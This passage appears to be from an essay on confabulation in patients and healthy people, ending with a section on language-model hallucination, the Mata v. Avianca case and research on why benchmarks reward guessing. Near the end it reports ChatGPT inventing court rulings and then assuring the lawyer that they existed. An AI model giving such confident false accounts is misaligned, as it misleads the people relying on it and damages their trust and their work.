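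Haste also doesn't explain why a delusion lasts, because a person who makes up her mind on little evidence should be ready to change it on little evidence too. The beads task also differs from what happens to people with delusions, since the beads are not strange or frightening and nothing important in a person's life, such as a marriage, depends on which jar they came from.

People who feel persecuted also tend to blame others when things go wrong, and deluded people often have a stronger wish for clear and final answers. They seem worse at setting aside what their senses tell them when it conflicts with what they know. This last finding is more relevant to a man whose wife no longer seems familiar. But these findings all compare groups, and differing from the average does not make someone irrational. Most people get the four-card problem wrong, for example, so those who get it right are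 the unusual ones.

### Able to respond to evidence, but hindered

Carolina Flores argued in 2021 that people with delusions still have the ability to respond to evidence, but that obstacles, which philosophers call masks, stop them from using it. A runner who can cover ten kilometres in forty minutes may still fail to do so today because she is injured, tired or not trying. She has the ability if she succeeds when conditions are right. Similarly, a deluded person may be able to weigh evidence against the delusion, but strong bodily sensations or a powerful wish for the delusion to be true may prevent her from doing so.

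If Flores is right, the argument from evidence fails even if we accept that beliefs must be responsive to evidence. Delusions would still be beliefs, because people who have them are able to respond to evidence even when something blocks that ability. Her view would also affect how we judge the person, since it makes much more sense to say that someone should have changed her mind if she was able to.

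Some cases fit Flores's account. Ice water in the ear led the stroke patient AR to acknowledge her paralysed arm as her own, although her evidence had not changed. The water may have briefly removed an obstacle to an ability she had all along. But her behaviour would have been the same if the water had instead restored, for two hours, an ability that the stroke had taken away.

Ganapini argues against Flores that a person can believe something without currently being able to revise it. Some obstacles, called masks, keep an ability from showing but leave it intact, as foam packing keeps a china pot from breaking but leaves it fragile. Other obstacles damage the ability itself. Ganapini imagines Bob, who is so depressed that he cannot take in any sign that other people love him. His depression resembles a mask, because he sees these signs clearly once it lifts. But while it lasts, it disables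 the processes he would need to weigh the evidence, and he still believes that nobody loves him.

Flores could answer that Bob still has the ability in a more general sense, just as a runner with the flu still knows how to run and will do so again next month. That is a reasonable way to describe Bob, but it is less helpful for permanent brain damage, where the person will not recover and the "right conditions" would amount to having a different brain.

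Ganapini's other objection is that the ability to respond to evidence does not separate belief from imagination. Under the right conditions, a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone will respond to the evidence and agree that it is a banana, even though she never believed it was a telephone. If a deluded man ignores all the evidence, Flores would say that something is masking his ability to revise a belief, while Currie could say that he is imagining and nothing is being masked. We would need an independent way to tell which of them is right before we could use masks as an explanation.

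This objection is weaker than it seems, because Flores needs to show only that a person can believe something without responding to evidence against it. Other signs, such as the distress and invented explanations that Ganapini describes, can help to show that a particular patient believes the delusion. The more serious problem for Flores is identifying what masks a patient's ability to respond to evidence. A wish can plausibly mask it in a woman who believes that a stranger loves her, but it is much harder to name the wish or sensation that stops a man from noticing that nobody has shot him on the way to the kiosk.

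## Invented memories and invented reasons in people

Delusions can last for years, but many confabulations begin only when somebody asks a question. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff gave the classic description in 1889. When asked how he had been spending his time, a patient who had been in bed for two months might say that he had taken a ride into town the day before. Other patients described conversations that had never happened.

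Korsakoff syndrome, as doctors now call it, is a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. People with it can often talk fluently and remember their youth, but they retain very little of the past few days. The man in bed believed that he had been into town, so he was not lying. It is uncertain how typical he was. *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients* notes that most descriptions of confabulation in these patients are anecdotal and that few researchers have studied it systematically.

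### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation

In 1987 the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished two types of confabulation. A provoked confabulation is a mistake a person makes when his memory is tested, such as adding an event when he retells a short story. A spontaneous confabulation arises without such prompting. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a woman in her fifties who insisted that she had to leave hospital to feed her baby, although her child was over thirty.

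Kopelman compared the mistakes that Korsakoff and Alzheimer's patients made in recalling a story with those that healthy people made after a much longer delay. He suggested that provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory. Everyone fills in details when recalling an event, and people guess more when the memory is weaker. He thought spontaneous confabulation may require frontal lobe damage as well as memory loss.

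If Kopelman is right, provoked confabulation gives us little reason to call anyone irrational. A patient who muddles a story ten minutes after hearing it has forgotten part of it, as other people do after a week. The woman with the baby is harder to excuse, because her age and her adult child were evidence against what she said.

Schnider and his colleagues tested whether the two types are separate disorders in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (1996). They studied 16 patients with memory loss and counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator if he had ever acted on a confabulation. To measure provoked confabulation, they gave the patients a list of words to learn and counted the words they wrongly remembered. Some patients had only the spontaneous type and others only the provoked type, which suggests that one is not a milder form of the other.

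According to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*, many researchers still use the distinction, but some deny that the types are distinct. They disagree partly because researchers have used "spontaneous" in different ways. Some reserved the word for elaborate or grandiose stories, so they might have classified the woman who wanted to feed her baby differently than Schnider did.

### Why patients confabulate

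One explanation is that the patient's search for a memory goes wrong. If I try to remember what I did last Tuesday, I start from clues, such as where I usually am on Tuesdays, and look for an event that fits. A damaged search may find an event from the wrong year or combine several events into one. The patient may well have taken the ride into town, but long before his illness.

Another explanation is that the patient fails to check what the search brings up. Healthy people also think of the wrong event at first, but they usually notice the mistake before they say it. Schnider holds that before we become aware of our memories, the brain normally sorts those that concern the present from those that do not. He calls this reality filtering.

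One of his tests of reality filtering works as follows:

1. The patient sees a series of pictures, some of them more than once, and has to say which ones have already appeared.
2. Later he sees the same pictures in a different order and has to identify only those that repeat within the new series.
3. Every picture is now familiar, so he has to distinguish the ones he saw a moment ago from the ones he saw only in the earlier series.

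Patients who act on their confabulations tend to do badly in the second series because they treat the older memories as current. A later study, *Forms of confabulation* (2012), found that failure on two tests of reality filtering was strongly associated with disorientation and with confabulations that patients acted on. Confabulations that came up only in conversation seemed to have various causes.

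The psychologist Morris Moscovitch reported a case in 1989 in which the checking partly worked. His patient, HW, had been married for more than thirty years but said he had been married for about four months. When Moscovitch asked how many children he had, HW correctly said four, laughed, and added that this was not bad for four months. He also knew the eldest was 32. Moscovitch asked how he could have had them in so short a time, and HW replied that they were adopted. He agreed that it all sounded a little strange.

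HW resembles JK, who explained away her heartbeat by making an exception for herself. He noticed a contradiction and removed it, so his procedural rationality was largely intact. But he did so by inventing an adoption, when his children's ages should have made him doubt the four months. He also seems to have been less attached to his story than JK was to hers.

Patients' motives may matter too. Doctors once commonly assumed that patients invent memories to avoid the embarrassment of having none. Schnider's group tested this by asking their 16 patients about things that do not exist. The confabulators answered no more of these questions than the other patients did, though they should have answered more if they had an urge to fill gaps. They could leave a question unanswered when nothing came to mind, which suggests that in their other answers something did come to mind and seemed to them like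 a memory.

Wishes could still influence which false memory comes up. In 2004 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues reported a patient whose confabulations were mostly more pleasant than his real circumstances. But Kopelman and two colleagues found in 2010 that many confabulations carried strong emotion that was often unpleasant. A wish may explain why a patient remembers a ride into town rather than a visit to the dentist, but not why he fails to notice that he has been in bed for two months.

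### A paralysed arm that could point

Confabulation can come close to delusion. Ramachandran's patient FD said that she was clapping although her left arm had not moved. When Ramachandran asked her to point to his nose with her left hand, the hand also stayed still, but she said that she was pointing and could see it about two inches from his nose. Doctors call such unawareness of a disability anosognosia. Other patients with the condition admit that the arm is not moving but offer an excuse, such as arthritis or tiredness.

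FD's lasting conviction that her arm worked fits the rough definition of a delusion. Her claim that her hand was two inches from the doctor's nose is more like a confabulation, because she made it up on the spot to answer his question. A person can therefore have a lasting delusion and confabulate whenever somebody challenges it. Capgras patients do this when they point to imaginary differences between the wife and the "stranger".

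Ramachandran tested whether patients like FD know that they are paralysed but are unwilling to admit it. He offered several of them a choice between a one-handed task with a small reward and a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, with a larger one. Stroke patients who knew about their paralysis chose the one-handed task. The patients who denied it usually chose the two-handed task, struggled with it, failed, and chose it again when he repeated the offer. They acted on their belief that they were not paralysed even though they lost the smaller reward by doing so, unlike the man who bought an ice cream among his supposed assassins.

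But their brains still held some of the information. Pouring ice water into the left ear had led the stroke patient AR to acknowledge her arm. When Ramachandran did the same to another patient, BM, she said that her left arm was paralysed and had been for several days. After the effect wore off, she denied the paralysis again and claimed to have told the doctor that both arms were fine.

BM must have stored some record of her condition during the days she denied it, because she later knew how long it had lasted. If having evidence means having it stored in the brain, she was ignoring her evidence. If it means being able to use it, she had none until the water reached her ear. The second meaning is more natural when we criticise a person's reasoning, because we don't blame people for failing to use what they can't recall.

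### Four identical pairs of stockings

Healthy people also give confident explanations that are probably wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described asking passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The 52 participants strongly preferred the rightmost pair, choosing it almost four times as often as the leftmost.

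Nobody mentioned the stockings' position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance suggesting they thought the interviewer was mad. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position mattered. Shoppers may be used to looking at everything before deciding, which would favour what they see last.

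They had not planned to study position. They were trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, and failed. They looked for situations in which people would be wrong about themselves, but their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples of various products. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name the detergent Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever mentioned the words as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

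People also claimed influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had made the extract more moving. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same thing.

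The agreement between readers and non-readers is the best evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They argued that people explain their own responses by relying on general ideas about what is likely to influence someone, such as the idea that a vivid description makes a scene more moving, rather than by observing what happened in their minds. If the readers had observed the passage's effect on themselves, they should have known something that the other students could only guess. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) draws on more recent research and similarly concludes that we interpret ourselves with the same mental processes we use to understand other people.

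People can still be right about themselves under Nisbett and Wilson's theory. If a man says that he jumped because of a loud bang, he is probably right, because it is common knowledge that loud bangs make people jump. On their view, he relies on that knowledge, as a bystander would, rather than on looking inward.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence has limits, several of which they pointed out themselves. The shoppers may have suspected that position mattered but not wanted to look foolish by saying so. Position may also have been one of several causes, in which case a shopper could be right that something else mattered more. Critics soon added that Nisbett and Wilson had never clearly defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report.

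*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, develops this last criticism. It argues that researchers have confused a decision process with the causes of that process. A woman who compares four pairs, finds the last one softest and chooses it may be able to report all of this accurately. But she could not discover by introspection that the pair felt softest because she touched it last, since that is a fact about what influenced her decision. The article also argues that researchers have wrongly equated introspection with reasoning and with recalling what one did earlier.

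This is a fair limit on what the stocking survey can show about introspection. But most people who ask "Why did you choose that one?" want to know what made the difference, and the shoppers answered as though they knew. The survey is still evidence that people explain their choices more confidently than their knowledge justifies, even if the shoppers reported the decision itself without error.

### Defending a choice one did not make

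Another weakness of the survey is that it measures an effect on a group. Some of the shoppers would have chosen the pair on the right regardless of its position, so we cannot say that any particular shopper's explanation was wrong. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) avoided this problem by using a card trick.

Researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, he used a hidden duplicate to give them the face they had rejected instead.

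People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Even with unlimited time to choose and two quite different faces, they noticed no more than 27 per cent. Including people who said in a later interview that they had noticed something raised the total to at most 26 per cent of all swaps. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

On most of the swapped trials, people explained why they had preferred the face in front of them. Some of their reasons could not have explained the original choice. For instance, a man who had chosen a blonde woman said he had picked the woman in the photograph for her dark hair. Other reasons referred to the original face, such as when a man holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had picked her because she smiled. Many answers were general enough to apply to either face.

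Independent raters who did not know which trials involved a swap judged how emotional, detailed and certain each explanation was. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices the person had never made. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, on which confabulation is normal even without a swap and truthful explanations need special proof.

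That reading goes further than the evidence. Invented explanations can sound just like real ones even if most explanations are real. A person whose photograph has not been swapped may really remember liking the woman's smile, even if he would have sounded equally sure about a reason he had just invented. The comparison does show that we cannot tell a real reason from an invented one by how confident the explanation sounds, and perhaps the speaker cannot either.

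Researchers have since reported choice blindness with jam, tea, voices, textures, financial decisions, and moral and political opinions. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which was famous but had not led to a research programme.

### People who notice the swap and keep quiet

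The experiment is based on the assumption that people who say nothing about a swap have not noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this assumption by telling people about the swaps at the end and asking them to pick out the pairs in which a swap had occurred. This version ran on a computer, without a card trick, and included eight swaps per person.

| | Colour photographs | Black-and-white faces |
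|---|---|---|
| People tested | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 185 (56%) | 110 (60%) |
| Unreported swaps correctly identified afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

With the colour photographs, most people who had not mentioned the swaps could later identify the swapped pictures. Ten of the 41 participants reported no swaps during the experiment. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, but then explained choices they had not made.

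If these people knew what they were doing, they were not confabulating, because a confabulation is sincere. They were playing along with what they took to be the rules. We can then learn something about politeness or obedience from their answers, but very little about rationality.

The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. People later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, though they wrongly picked out unswapped pairs at a much lower rate. The test also cannot fully separate noticing a swap at the time from working it out afterwards. Someone who sees both photographs again might remember which one he liked and which one he had to explain, and realise only then that they were different.

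The researchers also measured the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them. In the experiment with faces, they widened even after swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, so wider pupils are not good evidence that a person was aware of the swap. An earlier study had attributed the same effect to unconscious effort, and the pupil data alone do not rule out that explanation.

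In other cases people may have changed their minds. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett suggested this in 2021, and some comments in Tübingen support it. One participant said that the two pictures looked similar but that the one now on the screen was more vivid. If she preferred it by then, she gave an honest reason for her new preference and was wrong only about when she had formed it.

How much a choice matters also affects how often people notice a swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites experiments in which children noticed about 85 per cent of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and adults noticed nearly every change to their answers about whether they had cheated in an exam. We therefore cannot infer from the 13 per cent in the original study how often people would miss a swap in decisions they care about. The team in Tübingen also accepts that their findings may not fully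 apply to experiments with card tricks, where people may be more inclined to doubt their memories.

### When it is reasonable to accept the wrong photograph

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues asked whether people accept the wrong photograph because they trust the experimenter. They tested 77 students on a computer, using fifteen pairs of faces with three swaps. One of the buttons for giving a reason read "I chose the other card".

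After the first swap, most of the students saw a fake error message and went to ask for help. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he did not really know how. On the next swap, 44 per cent of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11 per cent of those who had met the competent one and 13 per cent of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In two more experiments, people were more likely to report swaps when they had less reason to trust the experimenters.

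In the few minutes between the swaps, the students had come to think a mistake was more likely, though their eyesight and memory had not improved. Bayes' theorem shows why that matters. Suppose a woman thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the experimenter will hand her the wrong photograph, and then has a vague sense that this is not the face she chose. Memory for strangers' faces is poor, so she could have this feeling even without a swap, but suppose it is twenty times as likely after one. Multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by 20 gives about 1 to 50, so the probability of a swap is only 2 per cent. If she has just watched the researcher struggle with his own computer and now puts the chance of a mistake at one in ten, the same feeling gives a probability of about 69 per cent.

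These figures are only illustrative, but they show that accepting the photograph can be reasonable. The woman gives proper weight to how unlikely a swap is. McKay thinks the Capgras patient fails to do this when he decides that his wife is an impostor. The calculation justifies the woman in thinking "I suppose I chose this one", but inventing a reason is a separate step, because the calculation gives her no memory of choosing it for the earrings.

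### The chicken and the shovel

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga thinks people invent such reasons because part of the left half of the brain, which he calls the interpreter, constantly explains what the person does. The idea comes from his work with patients whose surgeons had treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain.

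In these patients, each hemisphere of the brain sees the opposite side of the visual field and largely controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. In the late 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient called PS two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. They then asked him to choose matching pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

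The shovel was a sensible match for the snow. But when the experimenters asked PS why he had chosen it, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left side of his brain had seen the claw, the chicken and his left hand pointing to the shovel, but not the snow, and he gave an explanation that fitted what it had seen.

PS's case has an advantage over the stocking survey, because the experimenters knew what had caused his choice and could be fairly sure that the speaking half of his brain did not know. It is much less clear how far the result generalises. Surgeons now rarely perform the operation, and the best-known observations come from a handful of patients. All of them had lived with severe epilepsy for years before surgery, so their brains may already have been organised unusually.

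The patients also differ from one another, and their brains may be less divided than the classic account suggests. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported two patients who could say whether and where something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, whether they answered aloud or with either hand, but who still could not compare pictures on opposite sides. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz replied that information may pass between the halves of the brain through small movements or through connections that the surgeons left intact. Neither side disputes that PS said what he did. But if the halves can share information, we cannot assume that the speaking half lacks the relevant information whenever a patient gives an odd explanation.

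Healthy people have an intact corpus callosum, so if they lack information, the cause is different from PS's. His case supports the conclusion that a person can produce a plausible reason without access to the real one and without noticing that anything is missing. It does not establish how often healthy people do this.

### What the mistake is

A person who invents a reason says something that may be false, feels sure of it, and does not say "I don't know". These are three different things, and each may or may not be a fault.

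A belief is not irrational just because it is false, as the man who believed Jones shows. Invented reasons may not be false at all. A shopper who says she chose a pair of stockings because they felt softer may be right that they felt softer to her and that this is why she chose them, even though all four pairs were the same.

Her confidence is easier to criticise. She is relying on a general idea of what makes stockings attractive, and such ideas are often good enough to explain what people do. If she had used the same idea to explain a stranger's choice, she would probably have called it a guess, but she treats it as something she knows because the choice was her own. The choice-blindness experiment suggests that other people's confidence also fails to respond to evidence. Raters judged how certain people sounded, and the average was only 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but people sounded just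 as certain about choices they had never made as about choices they had made.

Whether the shopper should have said "I don't know" depends on whether she could have. Sullivan-Bissett suggests in *Irrationality* (2025) that in typical cases of irrationality, a better belief or action was open to the person. Singing along to Elton John in the car is arational, perhaps because there is nothing in particular the driver ought to be doing instead. By this standard, the shopper's answer looks mildly irrational, because she could have said the pairs were hard to tell apart. Some people do give answers like this. One participant in Tübingen called the choice a "50:50 decision", and Nisbett and Wilson remark that people asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name usually say it just came to them.

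Social pressure excuses what a person says more than what she believes. An interviewer who asks for reasons seems to expect some, and it may feel rude or stupid to have none. But if she privately thinks "I have no idea, but I'd better say something", she is not confabulating.

Korsakoff's patient should be judged differently. He seemed to remember riding into town, and people are normally entitled to rely on their memories without checking them. He would have had reason to distrust this one if he had remembered that he was ill and could not recall recent events, but his illness made him forget that too. If Schnider is right, the fault lies in a filter that works before the patient is aware of anything. In that case acquiring the false memory is arational, and the patient can be irrational only afterwards, when he notices the hospital bed and does not wonder how it fits with his trip.

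### Whether the speaker should have known

Hirstein's definition has six conditions, and the hardest to apply is that the speaker *should* know that her grounds are poor. He included it to rule out innocent mistakes. A man who repeats a falsehood from a good encyclopedia has no reason to suspect his source, so he is not confabulating.

But "should" might mean that a person with a healthy brain would have known, which fits Hirstein's view that confabulation results from damage to the brain processes that check a claim before the person makes it. It might instead mean that this particular person was able to know and failed to use that ability. We would judge the cases differently under these two readings.

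| Person | What she or he missed | Would a healthy person have known? | Could this person have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD | Her arm was not moving | Yes | Probably not |
| PS | He had seen snow | Yes | Not with the half of his brain that spoke |
| Somebody who received the wrong photograph | It was not the face he chose | Sometimes | Yes, if he had been looking for a swap |
| The stocking shopper | Position affected her choice | No | No |

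On the healthy-person reading, FD and PS are confabulating but the shopper is not, since healthy people do not know about the effect of position. This is a problem because her answer is one of the standard examples of confabulation. On the individual-ability reading, FD and PS are not confabulating either, so the definition excludes the patients Hirstein designed it to cover. Bortolotti and the psychologist Rochelle Cox raised this difficulty in 2009 and called such people's ignorance "faultless".

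A defender of Hirstein can say that the shopper needed to know only that she had poor grounds for her explanation, not that position had an effect. Perhaps any reflective adult should realise that we often do not know why we prefer one thing to another. This defence helps, but it asks a lot of her. Psychologists were still arguing about whether people have this kind of self-knowledge when Nisbett and Wilson published their paper, so a shopper in the 1970s could hardly be blamed for not knowing.

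It would be simpler to drop the condition and define confabulation as a sincere claim with poor grounds that the speaker does not recognise as poor. We could then ask separately whether she should have recognised this. Some confabulators would be irrational and others merely unlucky. But this wider definition would also include many ordinary mistakes, such as believing a rumour, unless we limited it to claims about one's own past and reasons.

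### Epistemic innocence

Bortolotti agrees that many confabulations are irrational but thinks it a mistake to stop there. She calls an irrational cognition epistemically innocent if it meets two further conditions:

- It brings the person a significant epistemic benefit, meaning one that helps her to gain, keep or use knowledge.
- At that time, she has no less irrational cognition available that would bring the same benefit.

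The name comes from an analogy with criminal law. A court may acquit someone who broke a window to escape a fire, because the act prevented something worse and there was no other way out.

A false belief is epistemically innocent only if it helps the person know or understand something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a person who has believed for years that he is a famous television broadcaster may become depressed and even suicidal when he accepts that he has been ill. His delusion protected him from misery, which is a psychological benefit. It would also have had an epistemic benefit if, for instance, it had kept him engaged enough with other people to go on learning from them.

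Bortolotti applies the idea to people who explain their choices. The shopper who says she chose the softest pair has made an ill-grounded claim. But by giving a reason, she also treats her choice as open to discussion, and the interviewer can reply that the pairs are identical. She may learn something from this that she would not have learned by shrugging. She also still sees herself as someone who acts for reasons, which Bortolotti thinks encourages people to reflect on their choices and make them more coherent in future.

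The shopper could not have given the accurate explanation, because she had no experience of position influencing her. Bortolotti argues that in other cases a person cannot accept the better explanation because it would be too painful, or because it would not seem to her to explain anything. She and Sullivan-Bissett have also argued that the distorted memories of people with dementia can be innocent. A woman who keeps talking about her career, even if she gets the details wrong, may hold on to some true beliefs about who she is that she would otherwise lose.

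A belief can have epistemic benefits and still be irrational. If someone offered me a library of reliable books on condition that I believed the moon was hollow, the belief would bring me a great deal of knowledge, but I would still have no evidence for it. Bortolotti accepts this. She claims only that irrational cognitions can have epistemic benefits, and the question of a belief's epistemic innocence arises only if the belief is irrational. So this is an objection only to someone who uses epistemic innocence to argue that confabulations are rational.

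The condition about alternatives is easier to challenge. The shopper could not have mentioned the effect of position, but she could have said, "I'm not sure, perhaps this one feels softer." That answer would prompt a reply just as well as a confident one, and she would be readier to accept the reply. Bortolotti could respond that people who keep admitting they do not know their own reasons may stop thinking of themselves as competent and stop reflecting. That might be true of someone who admitted it about every decision, but it is hard to believe that admitting it about one pair of stockings would have that effect.

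Invented reasons can also keep people from finding the real ones. Somebody who already has an explanation has no motive to look for a better one, and an employer who invents a respectable reason for rejecting a black applicant may never discover his prejudice. There is also evidence that invented reasons can change people's later preferences. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues which reported that people's preferences changed after they received the option they had rejected. A man who explains why he chose a photograph he actually rejected may come to prefer that face, and his explanation will then be partly true of him, although it was not true when he gave it.

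## A chatbot's invented court rulings: how such errors arise

Language models also give confident, specific answers that have no basis. The best-known example comes from a New York lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*, and the main record of it is Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

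Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit. Its answer made some general remarks about the law and supported his conclusion, but cited no cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT described rulings that did not exist. He quoted them in a document that his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed on 1 March 2023.

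One of the six invented rulings was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It had a docket number, a citation and the names of three real judges, but the docket number belonged to another case and one of the judges sat on a different court. The ruling first described Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Varghese, then a claim by Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Another invented ruling cited itself as precedent.

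Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the cases. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on two major legal databases. It answered the same way about the other rulings. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In May he implied that these answers had misled him, but in June he said he had asked only after he became suspicious. He also admitted he had looked for *Varghese* himself and not found it.

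Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had not checked the rulings and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. He saw nothing improper in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool.

### How common such errors are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which AI invented material, usually citations. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 4 June 2026 the total had reached 1,545, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

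The database covers only cases that led to a legal decision, and in a few of them nobody confirmed that AI was involved. It can't show how often models make such mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The total could rise simply because more lawyers use chatbots and more judges check citations.

Some legal research tools first search for real documents and then have a model write an answer from them. This reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in such tools.

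AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge on which a language model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly, got about 37 wrong and declined about 6, so its rate of 86 per cent is 37 out of the 43 it did not get right. The questions are hard, so people probably meet fewer errors in everyday use. All three companies have since released newer models.

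### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, trace these errors to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, developers train a model to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that appear millions of times in the training text, so a model can learn to spell even words that rarely appear there. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model can't work it out, however good it is at prediction.

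The model can still learn what a birthday looks like. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

To show that such errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes, Kalai and colleagues use the model as a judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and otherwise rejects it. They test the judge on a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them false ones picked at random. They then prove that

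error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. Ordinary training tends to keep δ small.

Suppose a model has no information about a woman's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the judge accepts only dates with a probability above 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one. Half of the test consists of correct dates, and the judge is wrong about all of them, so its error rate is 0.5. In this example δ is zero, and the formula gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model that picks one of 365 dates at random is in fact wrong 99.7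 per cent of the time.

Their other result, which relies on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates how many facts a model will be missing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, including 20 whose species she saw only once, there is roughly a 20 per cent chance that the next bird will be of a species she has not seen. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about capital cities, which the training text mentions repeatedly.

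Every citation to the main series of American appeals rulings has the same form, with a volume number, an abbreviation and a page number, so the form is easy to learn. But the volume and page numbers are arbitrary and cannot be worked out from a name like "Varghese". This would explain why ChatGPT's citation had the correct form but belonged to an unrelated case, *J.D. v. Azar*. Nobody examined the model's workings at the time, so we cannot be certain.

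Some computer scientists have argued that hallucination is inevitable, because any language model must answer infinitely many possible questions wrongly. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this theorem but deny that it explains the errors that occur in practice. Even an infinite set of questions can be very unlikely to come up, and they prove that enough good training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as we like. This is reassuring for subjects with plenty of data, but training data can't supply a birthday that nobody has published.

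OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be useless and would predict ordinary text very badly. So we also need to explain why later training, which is partly meant to reduce false answers, does not teach models to decline more often.

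### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student in an exam who guesses because a blank answer earns nothing. They looked at ten benchmarks, which are widely used tests for comparing models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give some, but perhaps less than for an answer with invented details.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, and let *p* be the probability that the model's best guess is right. If a wrong answer also scores 0, the expected score for guessing is *p*, so guessing never scores worse on average than "I don't know", even when the guess is almost certainly wrong. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score for guessing is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, which is better than "I don't know" only when *p* is more than 0.75.

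| Probability that the guess is right | Expected score if an error costs nothing | Expected score if an error costs 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

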